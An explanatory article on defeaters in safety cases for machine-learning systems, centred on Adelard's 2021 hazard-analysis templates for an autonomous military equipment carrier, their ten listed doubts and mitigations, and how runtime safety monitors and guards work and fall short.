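# Defeaters in the hazard analysis of AI-enabled systems, and the mitigations proposed against them

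## What are a safety case, a hazard analysis and a defeater?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write one before they put a dangerous system, such as a nuclear reactor or a driverless vehicle, into service. Someone with the authority to refuse, such as a regulator or, in British defence, a "duty holder", reads it and decides whether to approve the system. Much of the argument rests on a hazard analysis, in which specialists work out how the system could hurt people and what would prevent that. A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument. For example, the list of hazards may be incomplete, a test report may describe an older version of the software, or nobody may know how often a new component fails.

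Machine learning has made such doubts more pressing. In February 2021 the British consultancy Adelard finished a set of templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning. The customer was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research body of the UK Ministry of Defence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote the templates with two machines in mind, a surveillance drone and a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and left out autonomous weapons. The template for hazard analysis comes with a list of ten defeaters and possible mitigations, which are things a developer can do about each doubt.

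### Claims, arguments and evidence

According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the idea that designers should have to argue for safety, as well as run checks, dates from the 1970s. In the 1990s, engineers began to give the argument a fixed structure. Many authors now use the wider term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security.

In Adelard's notation, a claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is factual material such as a test report, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The top claim, "the system is acceptably safe", is too vague for any single test to settle, so the author splits it into narrower claims and keeps splitting until a piece of evidence can bear directly on each. Bloomfield and colleagues first divide their top claim by time, into claims that the safety requirements capture everything the system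 must do to be safe, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them afterwards.

Each split of a claim into smaller claims needs its own justification. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby split the claim that testing was sound into claims that the test procedure was sound, that the team tested the actual software, and that the "oracle" (the means of judging whether an outcome was correct) was sound. Even if all three are true, the testing can still be worthless if something else can spoil a test. The team must therefore also claim that nothing else can, which engineers call a side claim. Side claims are easy to leave out, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that they often omit them from their own outlines for brevity, though a real case would need them.

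### Hazard analysis, step by step

For the equipment carrier, analysts start from an accident they want to prevent, such as the vehicle running over someone on foot. The hazard is the situation that can lead to that accident, in this case the vehicle moving towards a person without slowing. Analysts then look for causes of the hazard. The brakes might fail, the route planner might be designed on the assumption that pedestrians always use the crossings, or the camera software might mistake a crouching soldier for a bush. To find such causes, analysts draw on earlier projects, checklists and walkthroughs with guide words, in which a group goes through the design and asks what would happen if each function were performed late, to excess or not at all.

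Next they estimate risk, which combines likelihood with severity. Defence analysts commonly grade severity from a minor injury, through a major injury or a single death, to multiple deaths. They may express likelihood in words or numbers. In one example from Bloomfield and colleagues, "remote" means a probability of 10⁻⁵ over a year. A risk matrix, which is a table of likelihood against severity, shows which combinations the project can accept.

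Finally, analysts look for controls. A control removes a cause of the hazard, or detects and manages it by design or in operation. A separate proximity sensor that cuts the motor would be a design control, and a rule that keeps people out of the vehicle's area would be an operational one. Analysts then score the risk again with the controls in place and compare the two scores. They record all of this in a hazard log. Under UK defence guidance, they start the log early enough to shape the first requirements and revise it for as long as the system is in use.

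Tolerable risk is risk that the responsible authority or society will accept for the benefit gained. British practice also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that a developer passes only after making every practicable risk reduction. A tolerable risk can still fail this test if a cheap and obvious control is missing.

The safety case depends on requirements derived from the hazard analysis. If the analysts miss a hazard, nobody writes a requirement against it, and the finished system can meet all its requirements and still kill someone. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an analysis is complete and valid if suitably qualified and experienced personnel (SQEP) follow appropriate methods. That argument is reasonable for a technology with a long record, but for a new one it leaves open who counts as qualified and which methods are appropriate.

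### Three kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how such questions enter a safety case. Its example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and usage logs that contain no user errors.

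A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, experts find a marking on the keypad that people could read in two ways. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the reviewers having looked at an outdated design. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not establish the claim, even though the evidence is sound and the claim may well be true. For example, the logs are accurate and show no errors, but too few people tried the device to encounter every situation in which a marking could mislead.

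The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If a key is confusing, the team needs to redesign it. If the review used the wrong drawing, the team needs to repeat the review, though the keypad itself may be fine. If the trials were too small, the team can run more of them or make a weaker claim.

Goodenough and colleagues also proposed writing confidence as i|n, "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts that people have identified and i is the number that argument or evidence has eliminated. For the keypad claim, they count six doubts at the finest level of detail and eliminate four, which gives 4|6. The two remaining doubts are that the users in the trial were not typical and that the conditions of use were not typical. The expression is not a fraction and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. It is also unsuitable for comparing two systems, because a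 diligent team that thinks of more doubts will have a larger n. Goodenough and colleagues care mainly about the doubts that remain, because someone has to decide whether those deserve more work.

### From philosophy to engineering

Philosophers used the vocabulary of defeat before engineers did. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into philosophy in the late 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, he had noticed that a contract can satisfy the standard definition and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. Roderick Chisholm took the term into epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and from 1967 John Pollock developed it into a theory of reasons and what defeats them.

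Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses swans to explain the difference between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some swans are not white, his statement is also a rebutting defeater, though a weaker one. If a reliable friend then says that Herbert is incompetent, that is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that Herbert's statement gave, but it is no reason to think that all swans are white or to doubt that Herbert made the statement.

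Pollock recognises only these two kinds. On his account, a defeater can force someone to give up a conclusion while still accepting every premise, so his scheme leaves out attacks on the premises themselves. A philosopher can take the observed swans as given, but an engineer's premises are logs and review reports, which are wrong often enough to justify a third category. Goodenough and colleagues added one and called it undermining. They combined Pollock's idea with eliminative induction, which goes back to Francis Bacon and in which people gain confidence in a claim only by removing the reasons for doubting it. The resulting method is called eliminative argumentation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) summarises its notation, in which rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "unless"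 and undermining ones with "but".

Assurance 2.0, the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2020, makes the search for defeaters a documented part of every safety case, as the hazard log is of safety engineering. They want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them and a doubt has fewer places to hide. For the steps that rest directly on evidence they borrow a measure from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. If c is the claim and e the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

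(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a good result has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The weight is then 0.8. If the result is equally probable either way, the weight is zero, however impressive it looks on paper.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to an oracle that a team has validated only against the previous version of its software. The requirements have since changed a little, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the old validation zero weight. That seems too harsh, since an oracle that judged the old version badly would be less likely to judge the new one well. But in most cases they want only rough grades of low, medium and high rather than numbers, and the exercise forces the team to ask what the old result shows about the parts that changed.

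Bloomfield also co-wrote the 2021 templates, which follow Pollock in naming only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. They define an undercutting defeater loosely, as a reason for doubting a claim. They have no separate name for doubts about the evidence itself, but they cover these doubts by requiring users to show that each piece of evidence supports its claim and, as a separate claim, that the evidence is trustworthy.

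### A defeater is not a hazard

A defeater differs from a hazard in that it threatens the argument that people are safe, rather than the people themselves. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone. The safety case contains the claim "The battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight", and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." The hazard is that the drone loses power in the air. The defeater can be present without the hazard, because the battery may be full even if the monitor is uncalibrated. In that case, the operator has lost only the reason for believing the claim. Despite the "unless", this comes closest to an undermining defeater, since the doubt concerns the monitor's reading.

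A hazard and a defeater can share a cause. An operator who trusts a faulty monitor may launch with a nearly empty battery, so the fault also belongs in the hazard log. And a hazard found late, with no control against it, rebuts the claim that the system is safe. But the searches for hazards and defeaters start differently. In a fault tree analysis, a standard technique, engineers trace the events that could lead to a hazard. Someone looking for defeaters starts from a statement in the safety case and asks why anyone should believe it.

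Defeaters can also come from people. Operators on the ground monitor a robotic arm used in human spaceflight by reading its telemetry, the measurements it sends back. The manufacturer MDA Space and the consultancy Critical Systems Labs have studied whether a machine learning model could help the operators spot anomalies. The operators would still make the decisions, and the team's guiding principle is that the arm should be safer with the model than without it. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case that the team is building alongside the system, with defeaters about the operators as well as the model. Operators might trust the model so much that they stop looking for anomalies themselves, or it might raise so many false alarms that they ignore it.

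These are mostly undercutting defeaters. Even if the model detects faults as well as the tests indicate, the arm may be no safer. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, September 2025) presented early results. In the largest of four test sets, with 3,970 cases, the better models had a sensitivity of 96.7% (the share of anomalies they caught) and a specificity of 50% (the share of normal readings they correctly left alone). The overall pass rate was 96.6%, almost the same as the sensitivity, so only about a dozen of the cases can have been normal readings, far too few to show how often a false alarm would reach an operator. The team had not finished its argument against one of its human-factors defeaters.

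### Why machine learning makes doubts harder to remove

With conventional software, an engineer can usually answer a doubt by checking the specification or reading the code, but neither works well for a learned component. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that developers use machine learning for such tasks partly because they can't be specified in detail. The training data take the place of a specification. If the data include no crouching pedestrians, a reviewer has no document in which to notice the gap.

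A developer can add pictures of crouching people to the test set and show that the system recognises them, but this doesn't show that it will recognise crouching people in general. In ordinary code, an engineer could also find the lines that handle crouching people and check that they cover every case, but in a neural network the requirement can be traced, at best, to the whole network or to a broad set of training data. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, has not solved this problem either. Bloomfield and colleagues examined proofs that small changes to an input leave a classifier's answer unchanged, and concluded that the proofs added only limited confidence.

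The telemetry study illustrates this opacity. Gasperski and colleagues took normal events that the models had classified correctly and shifted their timing by one second, which should not have changed the classification. Their best models failed 30 of 150 such tests. The engineers found this weakness because they had thought to try that particular change.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that the most critical computer systems need assurance of less than one failure in a billion demands. No feasible amount of testing can show that, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They would rather put little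 trust in the learned part and surround it with simpler components that can catch its mistakes. Others try to assure the model itself through careful training and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that both approaches have merit, since the components that guard a self-driving car may themselves need machine learning to see the road.

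## Which ten defeaters were listed for hazard analysis, and with what mitigations?

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) released an interim version of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* to get comments from other engineers. They describe the templates as scaffolding, and supply outline arguments that leave the hard reasoning to the user. They did not think anyone could yet write a template for autonomous systems that, like a legal template for a will, needs little more than its details filled in. Their ten defeaters for hazard analysis are likewise starting prompts, and a project team would need to add its own.

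### The workshops and the vehicle

Adelard held two workshops in 2020 to collect defeaters. The June workshop covered requirements for autonomous systems, and the July workshop covered a learned sensor and its safety monitor. A safety monitor is a simpler, more trusted part of the system that checks a machine learning component and triggers a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping. People from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl took part, along with outside experts from the United States and Germany.

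Neither workshop was about hazard analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute their defeaters for the safety monitor to the workshops, but they give no origin for the hazard analysis defeaters, which they introduce only as "some potential defeaters". Some of these resemble entries in the requirements list, such as the impossibility of identifying every hazardous event and the lack of practicable design controls for machine learning, so the June discussion probably contributed. But readers can't tell how many experts raised a particular doubt or whether anyone disputed it.

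The equipment carrier is the more useful of the two machines for discussing hazards, because it moves among people on the ground. It stays out of marshes and minefields. It has only passive defences, such as armour plating or the ability to deactivate itself, so its military purpose rarely conflicts with safety. Several carriers may work in the same area, sharing it with soldiers and conventional vehicles, and possibly with members of the public, animals and hostile people. Technicians repair, refuel and update them. The carriers depend on satellite positioning, maps and telecommunications that other organisations provide. In the sensor template, a component trained on labelled images classifies what a camera captures.

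Bloomfield and colleagues call these uses "rather modest" and say that this reflects how difficult it is to justify the safety of machine learning.

### Six claims about a hazard analysis

The hazard analysis template divides the claim that the analysis is complete and valid into six subclaims, numbered CH1.1 to CH1.6. The first three concern the analysis's inputs, and the rest concern its outputs.

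CH1.1 is the claim that the risk criteria are adequate. For the carrier, somebody has to decide which mistakes by the camera software count as dangerous failures. Mistaking a bush for a soldier may only cause a needless stop, but the reverse could kill someone. The criteria also distinguish "involved" people, who work with the vehicle and can be trained for it, from everyone else.

CH1.2 is the claim that the process is appropriate. A checklist from an older vehicle probably assumes a driver. Without a driver, fewer people touch the machine, so there may be fewer physical hazards such as slipping in the rain. Functional hazards, which arise from what the vehicle does, become harder to control because nobody on board can intervene. A team that uses a simulator in its analysis must also show that the simulator is fit for purpose, which is difficult for an off-the-shelf product not designed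 for safety-critical work.

Under CH1.3, suitably qualified and experienced personnel (SQEP) carry out the analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues argue for this and describe the evidence, such as qualifications, experience and training. The team should include end users, safety specialists, and people who know the type of machine learning the system uses.

CH1.4 is that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. Accidents are fairly easy to list in general terms, but functional hazards, such as the carrier misclassifying a waypoint, depend on the system and even on the mission. Some conditions also cause more than one problem. Cold, for example, can make a surface dangerous to touch and slow down the computer. Developers of autonomous road vehicles organise scenarios by operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, weather and speeds.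 Bloomfield and colleagues suggest checking whether the domain description is complete, then analysing how the vehicle behaves within it.

CH1.5 is that the analysis identifies all credible causes. Analysts can leave out very unusual events as not credible if they can justify doing so. Machine learning adds causes such as biased data, overtraining and unexpected inputs. A machine learning component can also cause a hazard without malfunctioning. For example, if developers accept 90% accuracy, a component that gives one wrong answer in ten still meets its specification.

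CH1.6 is that the analysis identifies all potential controls. A team can check that it has looked for controls against every cause it knows about, but this will miss controls that don't relate to a particular cause, such as using more reliable parts throughout. Bloomfield and colleagues deal separately with whether a control is practicable, in their template for requirements.

They concede that completeness is hard to demonstrate for a qualitative analysis. For CH1.4 to CH1.6, a team can usually show only that it used all reasonable means.

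### The ten defeaters

This table paraphrases the full list from Bloomfield and colleagues. In three rows they write "multiple claims" without saying which.

| Defeater | Claim attacked | Possible mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify a feasible control | CH1.6 | Consider a fundamental redesign; consider whether the system is tolerable; limit its use |
| Hazards vary with the deployment | CH1.4, CH1.5 | Review the hazard analysis before use in a new environment; define the permitted environment strictly and review it before each mission; limit use in the new environment |
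| Tolerable risk is lower than for traditional systems, or hard to assess | CH1.1 | Have qualified staff review it; consider the wider implications of tolerability; limit use |
| It is hard to identify the involved personnel | CH1.1 | Set clear boundaries and agree them with qualified staff and duty holders; limit contact with personnel where possible |
| Simulation tools are unreliable, through lack of fidelity or faulty implementation | Multiple claims | Review the outputs for validity and benchmark them; improve the tools or review how they are likely to fail |
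| Qualified staff are hard to find | CH1.3 | Train staff; expand the hazard analysis team |
| Causes are difficult to identify | CH1.5 | Use simulation to expand the results or gain confidence in them; use staff qualified in machine learning |
| The likelihood of machine learning failures is hard to quantify | CH1.5 | Use staff qualified in machine learning; assume the worst case if necessary; gain experience through limited initial deployment |
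| Completeness is difficult to justify | Multiple claims | Use a broad range of qualified staff at every stage; use simulation to expand the results or gain confidence in them |
| Controls introduce new failures | Multiple claims | Review all controls for secondary failures |

The defeaters match the claims only loosely. If the carrier's team searches thoroughly and finds no feasible control for some hazard, CH1.6 could still be true, since the team may have identified every potential control and correctly rejected them all. The lack of a control would instead cast doubt on the higher-level claim that the system is acceptably safe.

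CH1.5 appears in three rows, more than any other claim. CH1.2 isn't named in any row, though the row on simulators covers part of it. No row includes the doubt that the method of analysis itself is unsuitable, although Bloomfield and colleagues say in their discussion that checklists may need adapting and that autonomous systems may need more dynamic methods.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest these mitigations but don't test whether any of them works, and in discussing requirements they warn that a mitigation may only reduce a defeater's impact. For example, if a team can't trace a requirement within a neural network, it can run more tests against that requirement, which provides more evidence but leaves the tracing problem unsolved. It can also state more precisely what the vehicle can and can't detect. This makes the claim easier to support, but the vehicle may then be less useful, and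 the team has to explain the new limits to the duty holder and the users.

When Bloomfield and colleagues finished the report, they were still checking the templates against their own criteria and planned to apply the templates to a specific autonomous vehicle next. They say the templates were well received, which is some evidence that engineers found them helpful, but little evidence that, for example, a worst-case assumption improves safety.

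### Mitigations that depend on one another

Bloomfield and colleagues list the defeaters separately and do not discuss how they interact. The analysis below is based on their table, but the counts and conclusions are not theirs.

Qualified staff are a mitigation in five of the ten rows, and another row is about the difficulty of finding them. Other mitigations also depend on competent people to review the simulator's outputs, check controls for secondary failures and revisit the hazard analysis before the carrier moves to a new site. Most of the table therefore depends on CH1.3, which received one sentence of argument. Even qualified staff may not be enough, since Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already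 believes.

Simulation has the same problem on a smaller scale. It appears as a mitigation in two rows, for hard-to-identify causes and hard-to-justify completeness, and as the defeater in a third.

Suppose the carrier's team worries that it has not found all the ways the camera software could miss a person. It simulates thousands of journeys, but the simulated soldiers only stand or walk. The team becomes more confident without discovering that the software misses crouching soldiers. An experienced specialist may notice the omission, and a team without specialists may still find the problem if its simulator is good. A team with neither has no other mitigation in the table for hidden causes or completeness, because those two rows list only staff and simulation. A team short of specialists is also less likely to notice that its simulator is poor.

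Even when both mitigations are reasonably good, they may fail together. In an invented example, specialists overlook a cause with probability 0.3 and simulation misses it with probability 0.4. If these failures are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. But if the specialists also chose the simulator's scenarios, they would tend to leave out whatever they had not thought of. The probability that both miss the cause could then be as high as 0.3, in which case simulation would catch nothing the specialists had missed.

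Bloomfield and colleagues address this sort of dependence when they discuss sensors. They calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, has a precision and recall of 0.991. (Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects detected.) They then ask for evidence that the sensors fail independently, or for a bound on their dependence, because all five might miss an object that was absent from the training data. Teams should ask for similar evidence when two mitigations are meant to back each other up.

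The rows on controls and tolerability are also linked. If nobody can identify a feasible control, one suggested mitigation is to consider whether the system is tolerable without one. But another row lists the difficulty of assessing tolerability as a defeater. When both defeaters hold, the team can't safely rely on a judgement of tolerability, so the remaining options are redesign and limits on use. The requirements template also includes the option to consider not deploying the system if the team can't show that it has reduced the risk to a level that is tolerable and ALARP. The hazard analysis list omits this option, though it would be just as relevant there.

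Limited deployment means restricting use by place, time, number or function while evidence of safety is gathered. It is a mitigation in four rows, but someone still has to decide that the limited use is safe enough. In their discussion of requirements, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a team assess whether early, restricted operation would increase confidence significantly and whether the increased risk in that period is acceptable. They expect this to need some quantitative modelling. Two of those rows list limited deployment because the team can't assess tolerability or can't quantify failures, so the team would lack the information the modelling needs.

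Even so, limited deployment is probably the most robust of the shared mitigations. One carrier moving at walking pace in a fenced yard can hurt only a few people, even if the analysts have missed a hazard. However, a carrier confined to a yard does little of the job it was built for.

A team should record which mitigations each answer relies on. If its simulator later proves poor, it should reopen every doubt it settled by simulation. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form that could hold this record. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Under the four that concern mitigation, a team would record a mitigation's limits, its reliability, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt a new assessment. None of the 16 explicitly covers a mitigation that fails when a different defeater holds, but the entries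 on limits and reassessment would be sensible places to note it. The form has been applied in two case studies so far, and trials with users are still to come.

### Comparison with a later taxonomy

A second list helps to show what the first left out. For their 2025 taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues searched two decades of literature for published safety arguments that included defeaters. They often found papers with partial safety cases and no defeaters. In the end they had six safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments that their own team had developed for small drones. Two of them independently labelled the defeaters and then agreed on seven categories:

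- **Logical fallacies** are errors of reasoning. For example, someone argues that a drone is safe because the forecast gusts of 17.9 metres per second are below its limit of 18, as if forecasts were that precise.
- **Contextual defeaters** arise in operation, as when a pilot miscalculates the length of a mission.
- **Evidence validity defeaters** concern the data and tests. A model that predicts wind may have had no tall buildings in its training data.
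- **Requirements engineering defeaters** include missing, ambiguous and outdated requirements.
- **Structural defeaters** are weaknesses in the design, such as having no backup transmitter.
- **Adversarial defeaters** involve deliberate harm, such as someone jamming the drone's communications.
- **Uncertainty defeaters** cover gaps in knowledge, random variation and risks that nobody has anticipated.

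Several rows of the Adelard table fit this scheme. Hazards that vary with deployment are contextual, unreliable simulators fall under evidence validity, and the difficulties with causes, likelihood and completeness fall under uncertainty. The shortage of qualified staff has no obvious place, because the human error in the taxonomy is mainly by the people who operate the system, whereas Adelard is concerned with those who analyse it.

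The Adelard table has no row for logical fallacies. The omission is at least partly deliberate, because Bloomfield and colleagues try to prevent faulty reasoning by building arguments from a small set of standard blocks.

The table also has no row for adversarial defeaters, and this omission is harder to defend. Bloomfield and colleagues do consider attacks elsewhere. Their list for the safety monitor includes the doubt that a team has not considered how security and safety interact, and they recommend PAS 11281, a British specification on the subject developed by Adelard. But they put the lack of a suitable threat model outside the scope of that template. A hazard analysis for a military vehicle that may meet hostile people needs such a model. Someone who wants the carrier to crash could jam its positioning signal or dazzle its camera, and would choose the moment when this did most harm.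 Failure rates from peaceful trials would be little help in estimating how often that would happen.

Agreement between the two lists is weak confirmation, because Gohar and colleagues cite the 2021 templates and draw on them for some of their suggested mitigations, such as auditing tests and assessing fidelity. They acknowledge that their sample is small and that their categories overlap, and they have not tested the taxonomy with users. The thesis *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* divides the subject differently, into four categories, all forms of uncertainty, and uses "defeater" only for uncertainty about the argument. Under that narrower definition, several of Adelard's ten, such as the difficulty of quantifying machine learning failures, would probably belong in another category.

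## What if no control is feasible, or a control causes harm itself?

When a truck has a driver, many of the controls in its hazard log can rely on the driver. If fog comes down or the brakes start to fade, the driver slows, sounds the horn or pulls over. The autonomous equipment carrier has nobody on board to do this, so many operational controls are unavailable. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest remote monitoring as a partial replacement, but it needs trained people and may not work in every situation.

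The project must then rely on design controls, but for machine learning these can be so expensive, slow or technically difficult that only a few are feasible. For example, a team might replace one neural network with an ensemble, which combines the answers of several networks, and find that it is too expensive to verify or too slow to respond. Controls can also conflict. A rule that stops the carrier whenever it is unsure can make it block a road that another rule requires it to keep clear for ambulances.

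"No feasible control" can mean that nobody can think of a control, or that one exists but the team considers it impracticable. In the second case, the ALARP test requires the team to defend that judgement and write down the costs and the expected risk reduction.

### Redesign, accept, limit or don't deploy

Suppose tests show that the carrier's camera software misses crouching soldiers, and nobody can fix the problem. Adelard first suggests a fundamental redesign, which could make the misses less dangerous. A vehicle's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing the carrier from 20 to 5 kilometres per hour removes fifteen-sixteenths of it. The team could also add a bumper strip that cuts the motor on contact, or have the carrier follow a vehicle with a human driver. Such changes cost much less at the design stage than after the prototype is built.

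The second suggestion is to consider whether the system is tolerable as it stands. This changes nothing about the carrier. It is a reasonable step if the team has learned something new about the benefit or the risk, but otherwise the team is only moving the line until the risk falls below it. (How authorities judge tolerability is a subject of its own.)

Limiting use reduces the number of people exposed, and it can restore some of the operational controls lost when the driver was removed. For example, a fence and a locked gate still work if the camera fails. But the limits need enforcing, and they help only if the hazard lies outside them. Uber's testing of automated cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, had both problems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the testing in *Collision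 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Software prevented anyone from engaging the automated system off a mapped route, but the weather limits depended on the human operator. The crash happened on a permitted route, on a dry road and within Uber's speed limit for testing. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing a road away from the crossings.

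The fourth answer, from Adelard's table of defeaters for requirements, is not to deploy the carrier. Only this answer removes the carrier's hazards completely. But the equipment would still have to be moved, and the soldiers driving it would face risks of their own, which belong in the comparison. A project should still keep this option open until late, because reviewing the other three has little purpose if the team has already decided to deploy.

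For missing design controls, the same table also suggests building a safety monitor.

### How a safety monitor works

A monitor is useful if checking a decision is easier than making it. The carrier's camera software has to tell soldiers from bushes. A monitor can use a much simpler rule, that the carrier must always be able to stop within the distance a range finder reports as clear. At 5 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared and half a second of delay, the carrier needs 5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 3), or about 6.7 metres, to stop. The monitor applies the brakes for any object closer than that.

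The permitted envelope is the set of states that such a rule allows. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether designers can find an envelope that is safe, lets the system do its job, and can be described in terms easier to assure than the machine learning itself. They also ask whether the monitor can detect that the system is leaving the envelope in time for a recovery action to work. The stopping rule does well on safety but may keep the carrier from doing its job, since the carrier has to cross grass and would stop for every tall clump.

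The checks inside a monitor are called guards, and Adelard's template has three types.

An environment guard checks whether conditions are ones that the learned component can handle. Gross differences are easy to measure. For example, a photocell can establish that it is too dark for a drone's camera. Subtle differences, such as a kind of scene that was absent from the training data, are harder. One method is to train the network to produce a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, along with each prediction P. During training, the developers calculate the error on the blend

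cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the correct answer. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.3 to the correct class, for which T is 1. If c is 1, the blend is 0.3 and the error is large. If c is 0.2, the blend is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86 and the error is small. A separate penalty for low confidence keeps training from driving c to zero everywhere, so c tends to be low mainly where the predictions are poor. But c is not a probability. The team needs tests to find the value below which the carrier should stop, and it has to repeat them whenever it changes the network.

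A health guard checks for signs that the component itself is under stress. One approach, attribution-based confidence, makes many copies of an input, each slightly altered, mostly in the features that had the greatest influence on the answer. If 93 of 100 copies get the same answer as the original, the confidence is 0.93. The method works with almost any network because it doesn't depend on the network's internal details. But it is a poor environment guard, because a network may give the same wrong answer to every copy of an unfamiliar scene. A measure that suits one type of guard may therefore not suit another. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a comparison that found more than 50 confidence measures for a single task, judging depth from pairs of images.

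A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against bounds, such as a maximum speed that falls in bad weather.

When a guard detects a problem, the vehicle takes a recovery action. This may be a brief course correction, slower driving with fewer functions, a temporary halt, or an abort in which it returns to its starting point or shuts down. Designers also need an "eyes closed" strategy in case every sensor fails, and the simplest is to slow down and stop. Bloomfield and colleagues would write the recovery actions in conventional software and keep machine learning out of the guards, so that engineers can verify both with established methods. This is sensible, but it limits what the guards can recognise. For example, a range finder can't tell whether a clump of grass has a person lying in it.

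### Where a monitor falls short

A monitor responds only to values outside its envelope, so it may miss large swings within it. The output of a learned component can swing widely after a tiny change in the input, and such swings often mean that the output is wrong. Suppose the carrier's software labels the same object a vehicle, then a bicycle, then a vehicle again. Each label is valid, so a check on individual labels would pass them all, even though the alternation is good evidence that the software has not identified the object.

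For some behaviour, nobody can define an envelope. For example, how close the carrier may come to a person depends on whether that person is standing guard, directing the carrier or about to step backwards. A fixed distance will be too small in some of these cases and so large in others that the carrier can't work. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a behaviour guard is infeasible for such complex behaviour.

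Shared causes of failure are a more general problem, because they affect any design in which one part is supposed to make up for another. Consider again the five sensors from Adelard's report, each of which detects 90% of the objects it should. If they fail independently, a majority vote detects an object whenever at least three of them do. The probability is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 ≈ 0.991.

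Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause, such as a gap in the training data, disables all five sensors. If each sensor still has a 90% detection rate overall, its rate in the other 95% of cases must be 0.9 / 0.95, or about 94.7%. In those cases a majority vote succeeds with probability 0.9987, so its overall probability of success is 0.95 × 0.9987, or about 0.949.

The vote now misses about 5.1% of objects instead of 0.9%, and testing each sensor on its own would not reveal the difference. Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps, because the vote would still miss at least 5% of objects. The team would do better to look for the shared cause or add a sensor that works on a different principle.

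The same applies to a sensor and its guard. If both use the same camera feed, mud on the lens can make both fail at once. Two separate devices may also rely on the same satellite signal or perform poorly in the same situations. Adelard suggests giving the guard a different type of input, running it on a different computer, or accepting some dependence and allowing for it when calculating confidence. The last option requires estimating the dependence, and few projects will have seen enough joint failures to do that well.

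Where no single sensor and monitor is good enough, Bloomfield and colleagues propose comparing all the sensors with a running model of the surroundings, which predicts what each sensor should report next. If one sensor's reading differs from the prediction, that sensor is probably wrong. If the readings from all the forward cameras differ, the sun may be dazzling them. If most of the sensors' readings differ, the world has probably changed, for example because someone stepped out from behind a parked truck, and the model needs updating. If an object could be a bicycle or a pedestrian, the model can keep both possibilities so that the planner can choose an action that is safe for either. The approach is promising for unstable labels, but it doesn't help with an object that every sensor misses, because the readings will then match the predictions.

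### Why most alarms can be false

A guard can also fail by acting too often. Suppose the carrier's guard checks once per second, and a real danger is present in one check out of 100,000. The guard catches 99% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in one out of every 1,000 safe checks. Over a million checks, which take about 278 hours, it catches almost all of the ten real dangers but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

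In general, if p is the probability of danger at a check, s the share of dangers caught and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When danger is rare, the false alarm rate, f, has the most influence on the result. In this example, it would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, for half the alarms to be real.

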